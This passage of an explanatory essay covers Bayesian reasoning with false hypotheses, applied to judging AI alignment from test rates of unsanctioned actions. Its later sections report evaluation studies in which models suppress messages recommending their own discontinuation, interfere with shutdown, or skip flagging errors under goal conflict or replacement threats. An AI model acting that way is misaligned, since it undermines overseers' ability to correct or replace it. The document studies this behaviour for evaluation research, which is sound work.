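With several parameters, D and V become matrices and the second formula contains D⁻¹VD⁻¹. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because V sits between two copies of D⁻¹. If the model is correct, V equals D and the two formulas agree.

In the example, D is about 95 and V is about 947. The posterior has a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 3.2 points across different sets of 100 tasks. The observer's 95% interval would therefore contain the true average of 12% a little less than half the time.

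The posterior can also be slightly too wide. This happens if every pair of tests contains one ordinary task and one goal-conflict task, because the number of unsanctioned actions then varies slightly less than it would if every test had the same rate.

Nott and colleagues describe one way to correct the posterior's width, called the Q-posterior. It builds the posterior from the slope of the log likelihood and an estimate of how much that slope varies. With enough data, its 95% intervals contain the KL-closest value about 95% of the time.

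Correcting the interval's width doesn't make the hypothesis true. The observer would have a sound interval around 12%, but her model would still give every goal-conflict task the same risk, when in fact some tasks always lead to an unsanctioned action and the others never do.

### Certainty between equally bad hypotheses

If two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the average log likelihood ratio is zero. The log odds then wander at random over a range that widens with every test, so the posterior does not stay near 50%.

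In the two-context example, this happens when the overall rate of unsanctioned actions is about 6.6%, as it would be in a random mix of tasks where slightly fewer than half were goal-conflict tasks. The log likelihood ratio of a single test then has a standard deviation of about 0.80 nats, so after n tests the log odds have a standard deviation of about 0.80√n.

After 1,000 tests, the log odds have a standard deviation of about 25 nats. Half of all runs end with odds above about 25 million to 1 for one hypothesis or the other, and only about 15% end with a posterior between 1% and 99%. After 100,000 tests, only about 1.5% end in that range. If two observers run the same tests on the same system, one could become practically certain that it is "aligned" and the other that it is "misaligned".

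Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this behaviour "ugly" and illustrate it with a fair coin. One hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets, and after a million tosses in fewer than 1%. They call a milder problem "bad", in which the two hypotheses have adjustable parameters and their best-fitting versions make identical predictions. The posterior still varies randomly between datasets, but it doesn't cluster near 0 and 1.

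An exact tie would be a coincidence, but a near tie causes the same problem for a long time. When Yang and Zhu changed the first hypothesis from 0.4 to 0.42, it became the less wrong of the two, so its posterior was bound to approach 1 eventually. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still had a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of this happening stayed above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

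This false confidence arose only when the hypotheses erred in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 with 0.42, which err in the same direction, the posterior settled on the better hypothesis. The "aligned" and "misaligned" hypotheses err in opposite directions whenever the real rate lies between 1% and 20%.

### Trees, economies and brains

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain a problem in phylogenetics, the study of how species are related. Biologists use DNA to calculate posterior probabilities for rival family trees and often get values near 100%. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave a sensible tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites. But trees that contradict each other can each get a probability near 100% under different assumptions about how DNA evolves.

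A statistical model of an evolutionary tree combines the tree with an account of how DNA changes along its branches. That account is always simplified, so even the model with the correct tree is false as a whole. In one simulation, Yang and Zhu generated DNA for four species on a known tree, letting some sites change faster than others, but analysed the data assuming that all sites change at the same rate.

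| DNA sites | Datasets in which a wrong tree had a posterior above 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0% |

Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 sites made confident errors more than four times as common. The posterior eventually favoured the correct tree, but a biologist with 10,000 sites cannot tell from the posterior that she needs a hundred times as many.

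Yang and Zhu argue that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in a method of inference, even if the user can be blamed for leaving the truth off the list. In the coin example, adding the hypothesis that heads has a probability of 0.5 would solve the problem.

The problem also occurs in economics and brain imaging. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy. One version had a posterior probability of 0.99, though the economists who made the original comparison carried on with the base version, whose probability was 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues then made 1,000 new datasets by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35% of them, one version had a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied between datasets, with five different versions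 reaching that level. In a brain-imaging study of 25 people listening to speech, the posterior probability was 1.00 that sound entered the modelled network through one region, but some of the resampled datasets gave equally conclusive support to another.

Oelrich and colleagues trace the overconfidence in linear regression to three causes: the hypotheses approximate the truth in very different ways, they are flexible in different ways, or they predict less random variation than the data contain. The first cause applies most directly to "aligned" and "misaligned", which are two widely separated rates with no hypothesis between them. If the hypotheses were 5% and 8.5% instead of 1% and 20%, the break-even rate would still be about 6.6%, but half of all runs of 1,000 tests would give odds within about 20 to 1, instead of 25 million to 1.

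### Averaging over resampled data

Resampling can also reduce the certainty. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, study a method called BayesBag. The analyst draws a new dataset from the original one at random, with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. She calculates the posterior as usual, repeats the process about a hundred times and averages the results to get the bagged posterior.

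Huggins and Miller prove that when two hypotheses are equally wrong, the ordinary posterior probability of each is equally likely to approach 0 or 1 as the data grow. If the resampled datasets are as large as the original, the bagged posterior probability becomes equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they are a shrinking fraction of the original's size, but not too small, it converges to 1/2. Bagging also helps when one hypothesis is somewhat better. In a case where the ordinary posterior puts almost all its probability on the worse hypothesis in about 1 experiment in 50, the bagged posterior gives that hypothesis more than 90% probability in only about 7 in 100,000.

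Huggins and Miller also tried ordinary and bagged posteriors on genetic data from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus, under five models of how sequences evolve. For each model, they found the smallest set of evolutionary trees that held 99% of the posterior. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model's set had almost no overlap with the other four. With bagged posteriors, the sets for every pair of models overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023), also by Huggins and Miller, applies bagging to parameters such as a single rate.

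The drawbacks are more computation and more caution than necessary when one of the hypotheses is true. The theory in the 2020 paper also covers only independent observations, so it wouldn't directly apply to an AI system's successive actions within one long task.

In the two-context example, a run of 1,000 tests that ends at odds of 25 million to 1 has a bagged posterior of only about 75%. For the 200 ordinary tests with 4 unsanctioned actions, the bagged posterior is still about 99.99%, because nearly every resampled dataset favours "aligned". Bagging can remove certainty that depends on which tests happened to come up, but it doesn't help when one false hypothesis reliably fits the data better than another.

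### The best available approximation

Updating can still help the observer choose between false hypotheses. If she has to forecast further ordinary tasks with one of her two hypotheses, she should choose "aligned", because its divergence is much smaller. The theorem guarantees that, with enough tests, she will find the hypothesis on her list with the best expected log score under the tests she used, though other tests may favour another hypothesis.

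The notebook *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) points out that KL divergence also governs how quickly a statistical test gains the power to detect that a model is false. "Misaligned" falls one nat behind the truth every six or seven ordinary tasks, while "aligned" takes about 255 tasks to fall that far behind. The posterior therefore roughly favours the false hypothesis whose falsity takes the most data to detect.

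The log score is also only one measure of closeness, and it heavily penalises a hypothesis that gives a near-zero probability to something that happens. Jewson notes that the result can therefore change a great deal when a model's probabilities for extreme outcomes change slightly, or when one outlier is removed. Suppose the observer replaced "aligned" with a hypothesis that the system takes an unsanctioned action once in a million tasks. On ordinary tasks, where the real rate is 2%, the new hypothesis is off by 2 percentage points and "misaligned" is off by 18. But the new hypothesis has the larger divergence, 0.178 nats per test against 0.153, so the posterior would concentrate on "misaligned". A company willing to accept any rate below 5% would then wrongly reject the system, although the new hypothesis would have led it to accept.

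## What can a credence in a false hypothesis mean?

With enough tests, the observer's posterior will approach 1 for one of the two hypotheses, though she believes both are false. It isn't obvious what that number is a probability of. The same question arises for the lower numbers people use in conversation, such as "I am 70% confident that this system is aligned."

The philosopher Olav Vassend calls this the interpretive problem. In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), he points out that Bayesians of every school read the probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is true, yet scientists routinely give positive probabilities to hypotheses they know to be false. For example, linguists compare family trees in which a language splits instantly and the two halves stay separate forever. They still give some of these trees positive probabilities, even though languages don't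 behave like that.

### The inconsistency, step by step

1. P(H) is the probability that H is true.
2. The observer knows that H is false.
3. Anything that follows from what she knows has probability 1, so P(not H) = 1.
4. H and "not H" can't both be true, and one of them must be, so their probabilities add up to 1.
5. Therefore P(H) = 0.

The argument applies to "aligned" and "misaligned" alike, so "70% confident" should be "0% confident".

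Steps 3 and 4 follow from the axioms of probability, so resolving the conflict requires changing step 1 or step 2. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, describes the conflict as a trilemma, in which these claims can't all be true: a positive P(H) expresses a belief that H may be true, H belongs to a list that the statistician treats as complete, and the list is a strong idealisation that is probably or certainly false. The last two are often both true in statistical practice, so Sprenger gives up the first. Vassend also gives it up, but replaces it with something different from Sprenger's replacement.

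### Quantities that exist outside the model

A false model doesn't always cause this problem. Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, contrasts the mass of an object with the slope of a line. A scale's errors never follow a bell curve exactly, so the usual statistical model of weighing is false. The object still has a mass, so it makes sense to say the mass is probably 2 kg, even if a bad model makes the probability misleading. But if someone fits straight lines to a curved relationship between air pressure and rainfall, there is no true slope for the probabilities to be about.

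"Aligned" can be used in either way. Suppose a company fixes a list of 10,000 tasks and calls a system aligned if its average rate of unsanctioned actions on them is below 5%. The system has such an average, so "I am 70% confident that it is aligned" has its usual meaning. If "aligned" instead refers to a single disposition that produces the same rate everywhere, it resembles the slope. People who ask whether a system is aligned usually want to know about situations outside any such list, so the company's definition is too narrow for their question.

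### Repairs that don't work

One repair is to assign the probability to the statement "'Aligned' is the best hypothesis on the list", which can be true even if "aligned" is false. Vassend objects in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* that such a statement has no likelihood. "Aligned" gives an unsanctioned action a probability of 1%, but the statement that "aligned" is the best hypothesis on the list gives it no definite probability, because that statement would be true whether the system's real rate was 0.5%, 2% or 6%.

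The repair can also remove the independence between observations that keeps Bayesian calculations manageable. Earlier tosses of a coin don't help you predict the next one if you know that the coin lands heads 30% of the time, but they still help you estimate the real rate if you know only that 30% is the best value on some list.

Another suggestion, which Vassend attributes to Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, is to report only odds, on the grounds that models are neither true nor false. He asks what odds of 5 to 1 on one such model against another would mean. Reporting only odds avoids the false claim that the list is complete, but the odds still need an interpretation.

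One could also read P(H) as the probability that H is approximately true. Vassend illustrates a problem with this reading using two models of the atomic nucleus, the liquid drop model and the shell model. They contradict each other, but physicists use both, and a physicist might be more than 50% confident that each is approximately true. The two probabilities then sum to more than 1. This is consistent, because both models can be approximately true at once, but Bayes' rule requires alternatives that exclude each other. The same problem arises when an observer estimates a rate, because if 12% is approximately right, so are 11.9%, 12.1% and infinitely many other rates.

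### The hypothesis closest to the truth

Vassend proposes reading P(H) as the probability that H is closer to the truth than every other hypothesis on the list, since at most one hypothesis can meet that description. Philosophers call closeness to the truth verisimilitude, and Karl Popper began its formal study in 1963. The observer has to choose a measure of verisimilitude to rank the hypotheses.

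On this reading, the probabilities of the listed hypotheses sum to 1 as long as one of them must be closest to the truth, which is nearly always the case. This removes the contradiction, and the test sentence becomes "I am 70% confident that 'aligned' is closer to the truth than 'misaligned'." Vassend insists that the probability still belongs to the hypothesis itself, not to the statement that it is closest. He needs this distinction because that statement has no likelihood.

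The probability now depends on which other hypotheses are on the list. Suppose the observer measures closeness by how far the predicted overall rate is from the real one, and has the beliefs in the second column below. Someone then suggests a third hypothesis, that the rate is 5%.

| Real overall rate | Her probability | Closest of 1% and 20% | Closest of 1%, 5% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 25% | 1% ("aligned") | 1% ("aligned") |
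| 3% to 10.5% | 45% | 1% ("aligned") | 5% |
| 10.5% to 12.5% | 5% | 20% ("misaligned") | 5% |
| Above 12.5% | 25% | 20% ("misaligned") | 20% ("misaligned") |

Adding a hypothesis to the list lowers the probability of "aligned" from 70% to 25%, although the observer has seen nothing new and her beliefs about the system haven't changed. It also changes the odds between the two original hypotheses from 7:3 to even. On the ordinary reading, a new hypothesis would have lowered both probabilities in the same proportion and left the odds between them unchanged. Vassend accepts that his probabilities are "context-dependent and contrastive", so anyone who reports one should also report the list of hypotheses.

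More seriously, Bayes' rule doesn't calculate the probability that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth. Suppose the observer draws 1,000 tasks at random from a large mixed collection and sees 62 unsanctioned actions. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives odds of 1.4 million to 1 for "aligned". Measured by KL divergence, "aligned" is the closer hypothesis if the real overall rate is below 6.64%, and the observed 6.2% is only just below that. An observer who initially treated every rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable would be about 69% confident that the real rate is below 6.64%, and therefore that "aligned" is closer.

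The two answers differ because a likelihood is calculated by assuming that H is true, not that H is false but closer to the truth than its rival. Vassend ends *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* by noting that the standard arguments for updating by Bayes' rule depend on the standard interpretation. A different rule may therefore sometimes be rational, but he doesn't supply one there. Until someone does, an observer can't simply relabel a posterior from Bayes' rule as the probability that a hypothesis is closest to the truth.

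### Closest on average, wrong about the rare case

The choice of measure can matter even more than the choice of rival hypotheses. Suppose a system sometimes takes minor unsanctioned actions, such as tidying a file nobody mentioned, and very rarely takes a severe one, such as switching off the software that monitors it. An observer compares the hypothesis that the system is "sloppy" with the hypothesis that it is "dangerous".

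| | Clean | Minor action | Severe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system in fact | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Hypothesis "sloppy" | 90% | 9.9999% | 0.0001% |
| Hypothesis "dangerous" | 94.9% | 5% | 0.1% |

The "sloppy" hypothesis has the rate of minor actions almost exactly right but underestimates the rate of severe ones by a factor of 1,000. "Dangerous" has the severe rate exactly right but puts the minor rate at about half its true value. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.006 nats per task for "sloppy" and 0.020 for "dangerous", so "sloppy" is closer. If 1,000 tasks produce 900 clean observations, 99 minor actions and one severe action, the odds move towards "sloppy" by a factor of 1.2 million.

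The log score's heavy penalty for near-zero probabilities doesn't prevent this. "Sloppy" loses 6.9 nats relative to "dangerous" on each severe action, but severe actions happen only once in a thousand tasks, so the average loss is 0.007 nats per task. "Dangerous" loses more than that through its error in the rate of minor actions, because minor actions are a hundred times as common as severe ones.

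Over a million tasks, the system would take about 1,000 severe actions, whereas "sloppy" predicts one. If a minor action does one unit of damage and a severe action does 1,000, the real expected damage is 1.10 units per task. "Dangerous" predicts 1.05 and "sloppy" predicts 0.10. "Dangerous" is much closer to the truth by this measure, so someone deciding whether to use the system would do far better to rely on that hypothesis.

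### Should practical aims affect a credence?

Vassend concludes from cases like this that practical aims affect which probabilities are rational. His own example is the relationship between air pressure and maximum wind speed in tropical storms. A researcher knows that the true relationship isn't a straight line, but considers only straight lines. She also knows that wind speed changes fairly little with pressure, and she knows the wind speed at one pressure.

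If she is designing a building to withstand storms, her largest error matters most, so she ranks lines by their greatest distance from the true curve. She then knows from her background knowledge that some very steep lines can't be the closest, so she gives them a probability of zero. If she cares only about the smallest error, any line that crosses the curve is as close as possible. Steep lines are more likely to cross it than shallow ones, so they deserve more probability. The rational prior differs between the two cases even though the lines and the background knowledge are the same.

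In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, Vassend generalises the example. Someone who knows that two hypotheses are false but gives one a higher probability must think it better in some sense, so she needs a way to rank them. Vassend argues that no ranking of the lines is correct regardless of how a person wants to use them, so rational probabilities for false hypotheses depend partly on practical aims. Philosophers call this dependence pragmatic encroachment. Many accept it for knowledge, but almost nobody in that debate accepts it for Bayesian probabilities.

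The strongest objection comes from standard decision theory, which represents beliefs with a probability function and aims with a separate utility function. The researcher's beliefs about the true curve don't change when her aim does. "Which line has the smallest worst error?" and "Which line crosses the curve?" are different questions about the same curve, so they naturally have different answers. She chooses the question according to her aim, then uses her evidence to work out how probable each answer is.

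Vassend would reply that this separation fails when all the hypotheses are false. This works against anyone who thinks a credence in a false line is meaningful without a ranking. But it doesn't show that evidence supports a line more strongly because someone wants it to, and the objector can accept everything in the example without accepting that claim. Still, two people who say they are "70% confident" in the same false hypothesis may be answering different questions, so neither can safely use the other's number without knowing its purpose.

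The objection works only if the researcher has beliefs about the true curve as well as about the lines. Similarly, the observer of the sloppy or dangerous system would need a probability distribution over the real rate of severe actions. If she has one, she can combine it with the damage such actions do and decide without a credence in either hypothesis. If she doesn't, she can't calculate what to do under the standard separation of beliefs and aims.

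### Supposing that the list is complete

Sprenger's basic account starts from likelihoods and does not use closeness. Likelihoods have a clear meaning even if a hypothesis is false. The chance of two sixes in two rolls of a fair die is 1/36, even if no die in the world is perfectly fair. Following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, Sprenger says that we find such a probability by supposing that the hypothesis is true and asking what we would then expect.

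He then treats priors and posteriors in the same way. If M is the statistical model containing all the hypotheses, P(H) is the degree of belief someone would have in H after supposing that one of the hypotheses in M describes the system fully and correctly. The test sentence becomes "If this system had to be exactly 'aligned' or exactly 'misaligned', I would be 70% confident it was 'aligned'." A person can say this without contradiction while knowing the system is neither.

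This reading fits Bayes' rule much better than closeness does. In the example with 62 unsanctioned actions, 1.4 million to 1 is the correct answer to Sprenger's question. If the rate has to be 1% or 20%, then 62 in 1,000 favours 1% by that factor. But the answer is useless for most purposes, since a rate of 1% would produce about 10 unsanctioned actions and a rate of 20% about 200.

Sprenger acknowledges that a probability of this kind doesn't commit anyone to a bet on the real system. He compares the statistician to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path without air resistance and then has to correct the result from experience. He says it is an open question, for models of every kind, how to transfer a conclusion from the model to the world. This transfer is the main problem for someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and a probability of "70%, supposing the list is complete"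 doesn't solve it.

Vassend objects that Sprenger doesn't say how to choose the prior, which here means deciding how probable "aligned" would be if, contrary to fact, every system had a rate of exactly 1% or 20%. Vassend suggests using David Lewis's account of counterfactuals and considering the possible world most similar to ours in which one of the hypotheses is true. Ranking worlds by similarity also ranks hypotheses by closeness to the truth, and vice versa, so he considers the two interpretations equivalent.

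Sprenger answers that the lack of guidance is an advantage, because subjective Bayesians allow different rational priors and his account shouldn't forbid that. He treats Vassend's proposal as one of several permissible ways to choose a prior. The claimed equivalence also seems to hold only for the rankings. With 62 unsanctioned actions in 1,000 tests, supposing that the list of hypotheses is complete gives near certainty, while asking which hypothesis is closer to the truth gives about 69%.

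### Weights for a forecast

One can also stop treating the numbers as beliefs and use them only as weights for combining forecasts. A weight of 70% on "aligned" and 30% on "misaligned" gives

$$0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 6.7\%$$

as the forecast rate of unsanctioned actions. The test sentence then means roughly "I expect an unsanctioned action on about 6.7% of tasks", which anyone can check by running more tasks. It also explains how two false hypotheses can be useful together, since a mixture of them may forecast better than either does alone.

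The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi take a related view, calling the probabilities inside a model "regularization devices" (roughly, ways of stabilising an estimate). Vassend regards this as "an admission of defeat" because it doesn't explain what the probabilities mean. For forecasting, though, a weight that improves the forecasts needs no further meaning.

Bayes' rule often gives poor weights for forecasting. After 62 unsanctioned actions in 1,000 tests, it puts more than 99.9999% of the weight on "aligned" and forecasts a rate of almost exactly 1%. The weight that best fits the same results is about 73%, which forecasts the observed 6.2%. Bayes' rule concentrates the weight on one hypothesis because it treats a single hypothesis as the source of all the data. It is better to choose the weights by how well the resulting mixture of hypotheses forecasts.

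When an observer chooses the weights to match the observed rate, a weight of 73% on "aligned" only describes how to mix 1% and 20% to get that rate. It isn't a 73% probability that the system is safe to use, or even that "aligned" is the better hypothesis. An observer with enough data to choose the weights this way could have reported the rate directly.

### Degrees of truth

All these readings measure confidence in a hypothesis with a number between 0 and 1. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) objects to a more basic assumption, that reasoning should assign credences to statements that are either true or false. He argues that statements can be true to a degree, and that we should reason mainly with models, which are structures that describe some part of the world. For example, a sphere is a model of the Earth.

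Ngo argues for judging models as wholes because breaking one into separate statements can distort how true it seems. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which sounds ridiculous because it rules out mountains. Ngo would say that the spherical model as a whole is closer to the truth than a flat Earth, and that it is good for astronomy but useless for deciding where to ski. He thinks Bayesianism is correct in the special case where people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and only one of them is exactly true.

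In the most popular reply on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth agreed that Ngo had found real problems but called degrees of truth "a step in the wrong direction". When someone says a shop is "500 metres away", the useful thing to know is how many metres off that figure is. A vague word such as "large" has several interpretations, and a single degree of truth hides which one the speaker meant.

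Ngo replied that sometimes there is no correct interpretation. A friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may never have thought about whether that includes people who have uploaded their minds to computers. In the comments on *Why I’m not a Bayesian*, johnswentworth answered that a Bayesian can represent the meaning as an unknown quantity that stays uncertain even when every physical fact is known. He compared it to a simple statistical model of a gas, in which the temperature remains slightly uncertain even to someone who knows the velocity of every particle.

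That answer works better for vague words than for false models. Probability theory gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, so it can't reproduce Ngo's judgment that "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true while an equivalent statement about distances is not. Part of their disagreement is whether this counts against probability theory or against the judgment.

Another user, abramdemski, defended degrees of truth as a step in the right direction. He argued partly that they capture comparisons between vague cases. For example, if you call Jeff bald, you have to call Sid bald too, wherever you draw the line. For "aligned", this works when one system behaves better than another in every situation. It doesn't rank a system with rates of 2% on ordinary tasks and 12% on goal-conflict tasks against one with 7% on both.

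Applied to the test sentence, Ngo's proposal separates "I am 70% confident that the system is aligned" from "The system is 70% aligned". The second sentence could express a settled opinion about a mixed record, but nobody has defined the 70%. Ngo admits that he can't define degrees of truth even in principle, and that Popper's formal attempt failed. johnswentworth's point about units is persuasive here. The hypothesis "aligned" is wrong by 1 percentage point on ordinary tasks and by 11 on goal-conflict tasks, and those two errors are more informative than any single degree of truth.

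Ngo mentions one exactly defined measure of closeness, the loss that machine learning researchers use to evaluate models. He adds that it depends heavily on the evaluation data. In the two-context example, the KL divergence of "aligned" is about fifty times as large on goal-conflict tasks as on ordinary ones.

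## How does the choice of tests decide which false hypothesis wins?

The hypothesis "misaligned" has the opposite pattern, with a KL divergence of 0.153 nats per test on ordinary tasks and only 0.023 on goal-conflict tasks. "Aligned" is therefore closer to the truth on ordinary tasks and "misaligned" on goal-conflict tasks. Which one the posterior favours depends on how many tests of each kind the observer runs.

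### A true hypothesis fits every mix of tests

Write g(c) for the share of tests that take place in context c, and p_c and q_c for the true and predicted distributions of outcomes there. The divergence over the whole suite is an average over contexts:

$$\mathrm{KL}_g(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c g(c)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, q_c)$$

A true hypothesis has q_c = p_c in every context, so the sum is zero whatever the shares are. Tian (2024) makes the same argument with log scores in *Lecture 3*.

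A false hypothesis has a positive divergence in at least one context, so its total divergence can change with the mix of tests, though the winner may stay the same. For example, a hypothesis that the system takes unsanctioned actions on 50% of tasks would lose to "aligned" under every mix, because it is further from the truth on both kinds of task. The winner can change only when each hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other in at least one context.

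*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the data follow the curve y = x², plus noise. An analyst who fits y = βx² will find β = 1 whichever values of x she samples, but if she fits the straight line y = βx, the slope depends on the sample. The best-fitting slope is 0.75 if the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.375 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

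### Two honest evaluators

In the two-context example, an ordinary test adds 0.149 nats on average to the log odds of "aligned", and a goal-conflict test subtracts 0.172. If a share s of the tests are goal-conflict tests, the average change per test is

$$0.149\,(1-s) - 0.172\,s$$

This is positive when s is below about 46% and negative when it is above.

Suppose two evaluators test the same system. One builds an everyday suite from records of what users ask for, and 5% of its tests involve goal conflict. The other builds a stress suite to learn how the system behaves under strain, and 80% of its tests involve goal conflict. Each evaluator starts at even odds, runs 200 tests and sees exactly the expected number of unsanctioned actions.

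| | Everyday suite | Stress suite |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 190 | 40 |
| Goal-conflict tests | 10 | 160 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 5 | 20 |
| Log odds of "aligned" | +26.6 | −21.6 |
| Posterior odds | 350 billion to 1 for "aligned" | 2.3 billion to 1 for "misaligned" |

Both evaluators have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and more tests would only make them surer. (With 200 tests, bad luck would reverse the stress suite's verdict in about 6% of runs. With 1,000 tests, it almost never would.)

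Even if we pool the results, which hypothesis wins depends on how many tests each evaluator ran. The 400 tests together contain 25 unsanctioned actions, which gives odds of about 150 to 1 for "aligned". If the stress evaluator had run 400 tests instead of 200, the pooled odds would have been 15 million to 1 for "misaligned".

They would also disagree if each estimated a single rate instead of choosing between 1% and 20%. One would report about 2.5% and the other about 10%. Each figure is right for its own suite and is wrong only if quoted as a property of the system.

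### *Propensity Inference*

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, tried an approach that depends less on the mix of tests. *Propensity Inference* examines how much the rate of unsanctioned actions changes when one feature of the situation changes, and puts much less emphasis on the rate itself.

Suppose a system interferes with its own shutdown in a test. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found one of the many prompts that can push a language model into strange behaviour. Both explanations fit the result, but removing the threat of shutdown while leaving everything else the same can help separate them, because only the self-preservation explanation predicts that the threat in particular matters.

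In the two-context example, goal conflict raises the rate of unsanctioned actions from 2% to 12%, which multiplies the odds by 6.7. Both evaluators could estimate that ratio from their own suites and agree, apart from random error, because it doesn't depend on how many tests of each kind they ran.

The researchers built 11 environments, each a simulated office job in which a system could take an unsanctioned action. In one, an assistant picks out the important messages for a chief executive and might hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a security analyst compiles a review and might fail to flag an incorrect automated decision. The researchers described the behaviour to look for in each environment, and GPT-5 classified the transcripts.

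They then varied 12 factors independently of each other. Six were strategic, meaning that they affect whether misbehaviour would serve the system's goals:

- whether the system has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether someone threatens to replace or restrict the system
- whether a human will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
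- whether its reasoning is supposedly private.

Three of the six non-strategic factors were instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour, acting independently and reasoning. The other three were the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label on the system's reasoning section. A few factors were missing from some environments because they didn't fit.

Altogether, the researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models, ranging from older systems such as GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They analysed them with a Bayesian logistic regression:

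$$\ln \frac{P(\text{unsanctioned})}{1-P(\text{unsanctioned})} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the factors, the functions c₁ to c₁₂ give their effects, and b is a baseline for each system in each environment. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about equal to one from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the log likelihood over a regression with only the baselines. Write S for the gain from the strategic factors alone, N for the gain from the non-strategic ones alone, and T for the gain from all twelve. The strategic share is then

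$$\frac{S + (T - N)}{2T}$$

The strategic factors' share, which averages what they add by themselves and what they add once the other factors are included, was slightly over half. For most systems it fell between 30% and 70%, though for six of the 23 there was too little evidence to calculate it. The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against unwanted actions and instructions about independence. Whether the action would work had little effect, which the authors take as some evidence against strongly consequence-driven misbehaviour. They add that their cues about whether it would work were subtler than their cues about goal conflict.

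The researchers also sorted the systems into four groups by capability and found no clear trend in the overall weight of strategic factors. The most consistent trend for a single factor was that more capable systems reacted more strongly to goal conflict, but that trend depended heavily on one environment.

In that environment, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The recent Claude systems almost always complied when there was no goal conflict. When there was, they often asked the user for clarification first, which the authors counted as an unsanctioned action. The authors acknowledge that asking may have been benign. When they dropped this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly in the two most capable groups, and strategic factors explained less of those systems' behaviour.

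### Averages from a real suite

The raw counts in *Propensity Inference* also show how much an overall rate depends on the test suite. GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in 5,309 samples from ten of the environments, but did so in 30% of 2,248 samples from the eleventh, the security review. *Propensity Inference* says that confusion about the task may explain some of the failures there. The overall rate is 9% if all the samples are pooled and 2.7% if each environment has equal weight. The break-even rate between "aligned" and "misaligned" is about 6.6%, so the pooled rate favours "misaligned" and the equally weighted rate favours "aligned".

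The researchers ran some environments more often than others to get the most information from their budget, so they did not intend the pooled rate to describe GPT-5. But equal weighting is arbitrary too, because it depends on which options someone chose to list. Three of the eleven environments, for example, are variations on the same scenario about suppressing messages. Within the environments, the researchers included goal conflict in 75% of samples because they expected it to produce more unsanctioned actions. They say there is "no canonical choice of a sampling distribution".

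Measuring relative effects reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The regression assumes that each factor's effect doesn't depend on the other factors. For some combinations of system and environment, the researchers estimated how much variation the best possible forecast based on the factors could capture. A regression with extra factors specific to each environment captured roughly half of that amount on average, and the regression with only the 12 shared factors often captured much less. The regression is therefore also a false hypothesis, and its estimated effects can change with the mix of tests, as the effect of goal conflict did when the researchers removed four environments.

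The authors also say that they had few fundamentally different environments, and that comparisons between systems are inconclusive because the systems differ in so many ways. They also say they didn't turn their ideas about how systems make decisions into explicit hypotheses. The results therefore describe what changes the behaviour but don't directly show whether a system is misaligned.

### Circular analysis

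When the researchers first ran their environments, they typically saw no unsanctioned actions. They had to modify the environments until some appeared, which creates a danger they call circular analysis.

Suppose that threats have no general effect on a system's behaviour, but that one in ten exact prompts produces unsanctioned actions 20% of the time and the rest produce none. An evaluator writes a prompt containing a threat and rewords it until she finds a version with a rate of 20%. She then deletes the threat. The result is a new prompt, which has a one-in-ten chance of being troublesome, so its expected rate is 2%. She concludes that the threat made the system ten times as likely to misbehave, but the difference arises only because she searched for a threatening prompt with a high rate.

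To reduce this bias, the researchers tested each modification on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen systems. They think this makes comparisons between factors fair, but they don't claim it makes the environments realistic. They also note that they still tuned the modifications mostly to common combinations, which could make the rates for rare combinations look too low.

A search also changes what a Bayesian observer should conclude. Suppose an evaluator tries up to 300 tests and reports only whether she saw an unsanctioned action. If the rate is 1%, as "aligned" predicts, she has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Under "misaligned", the chance is almost 100%. A positive report therefore favours "misaligned" by a factor of only about 1.05. Someone who mistakes it for the result of a single test will divide the odds of "aligned" by 20.

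### Reweighting the tests

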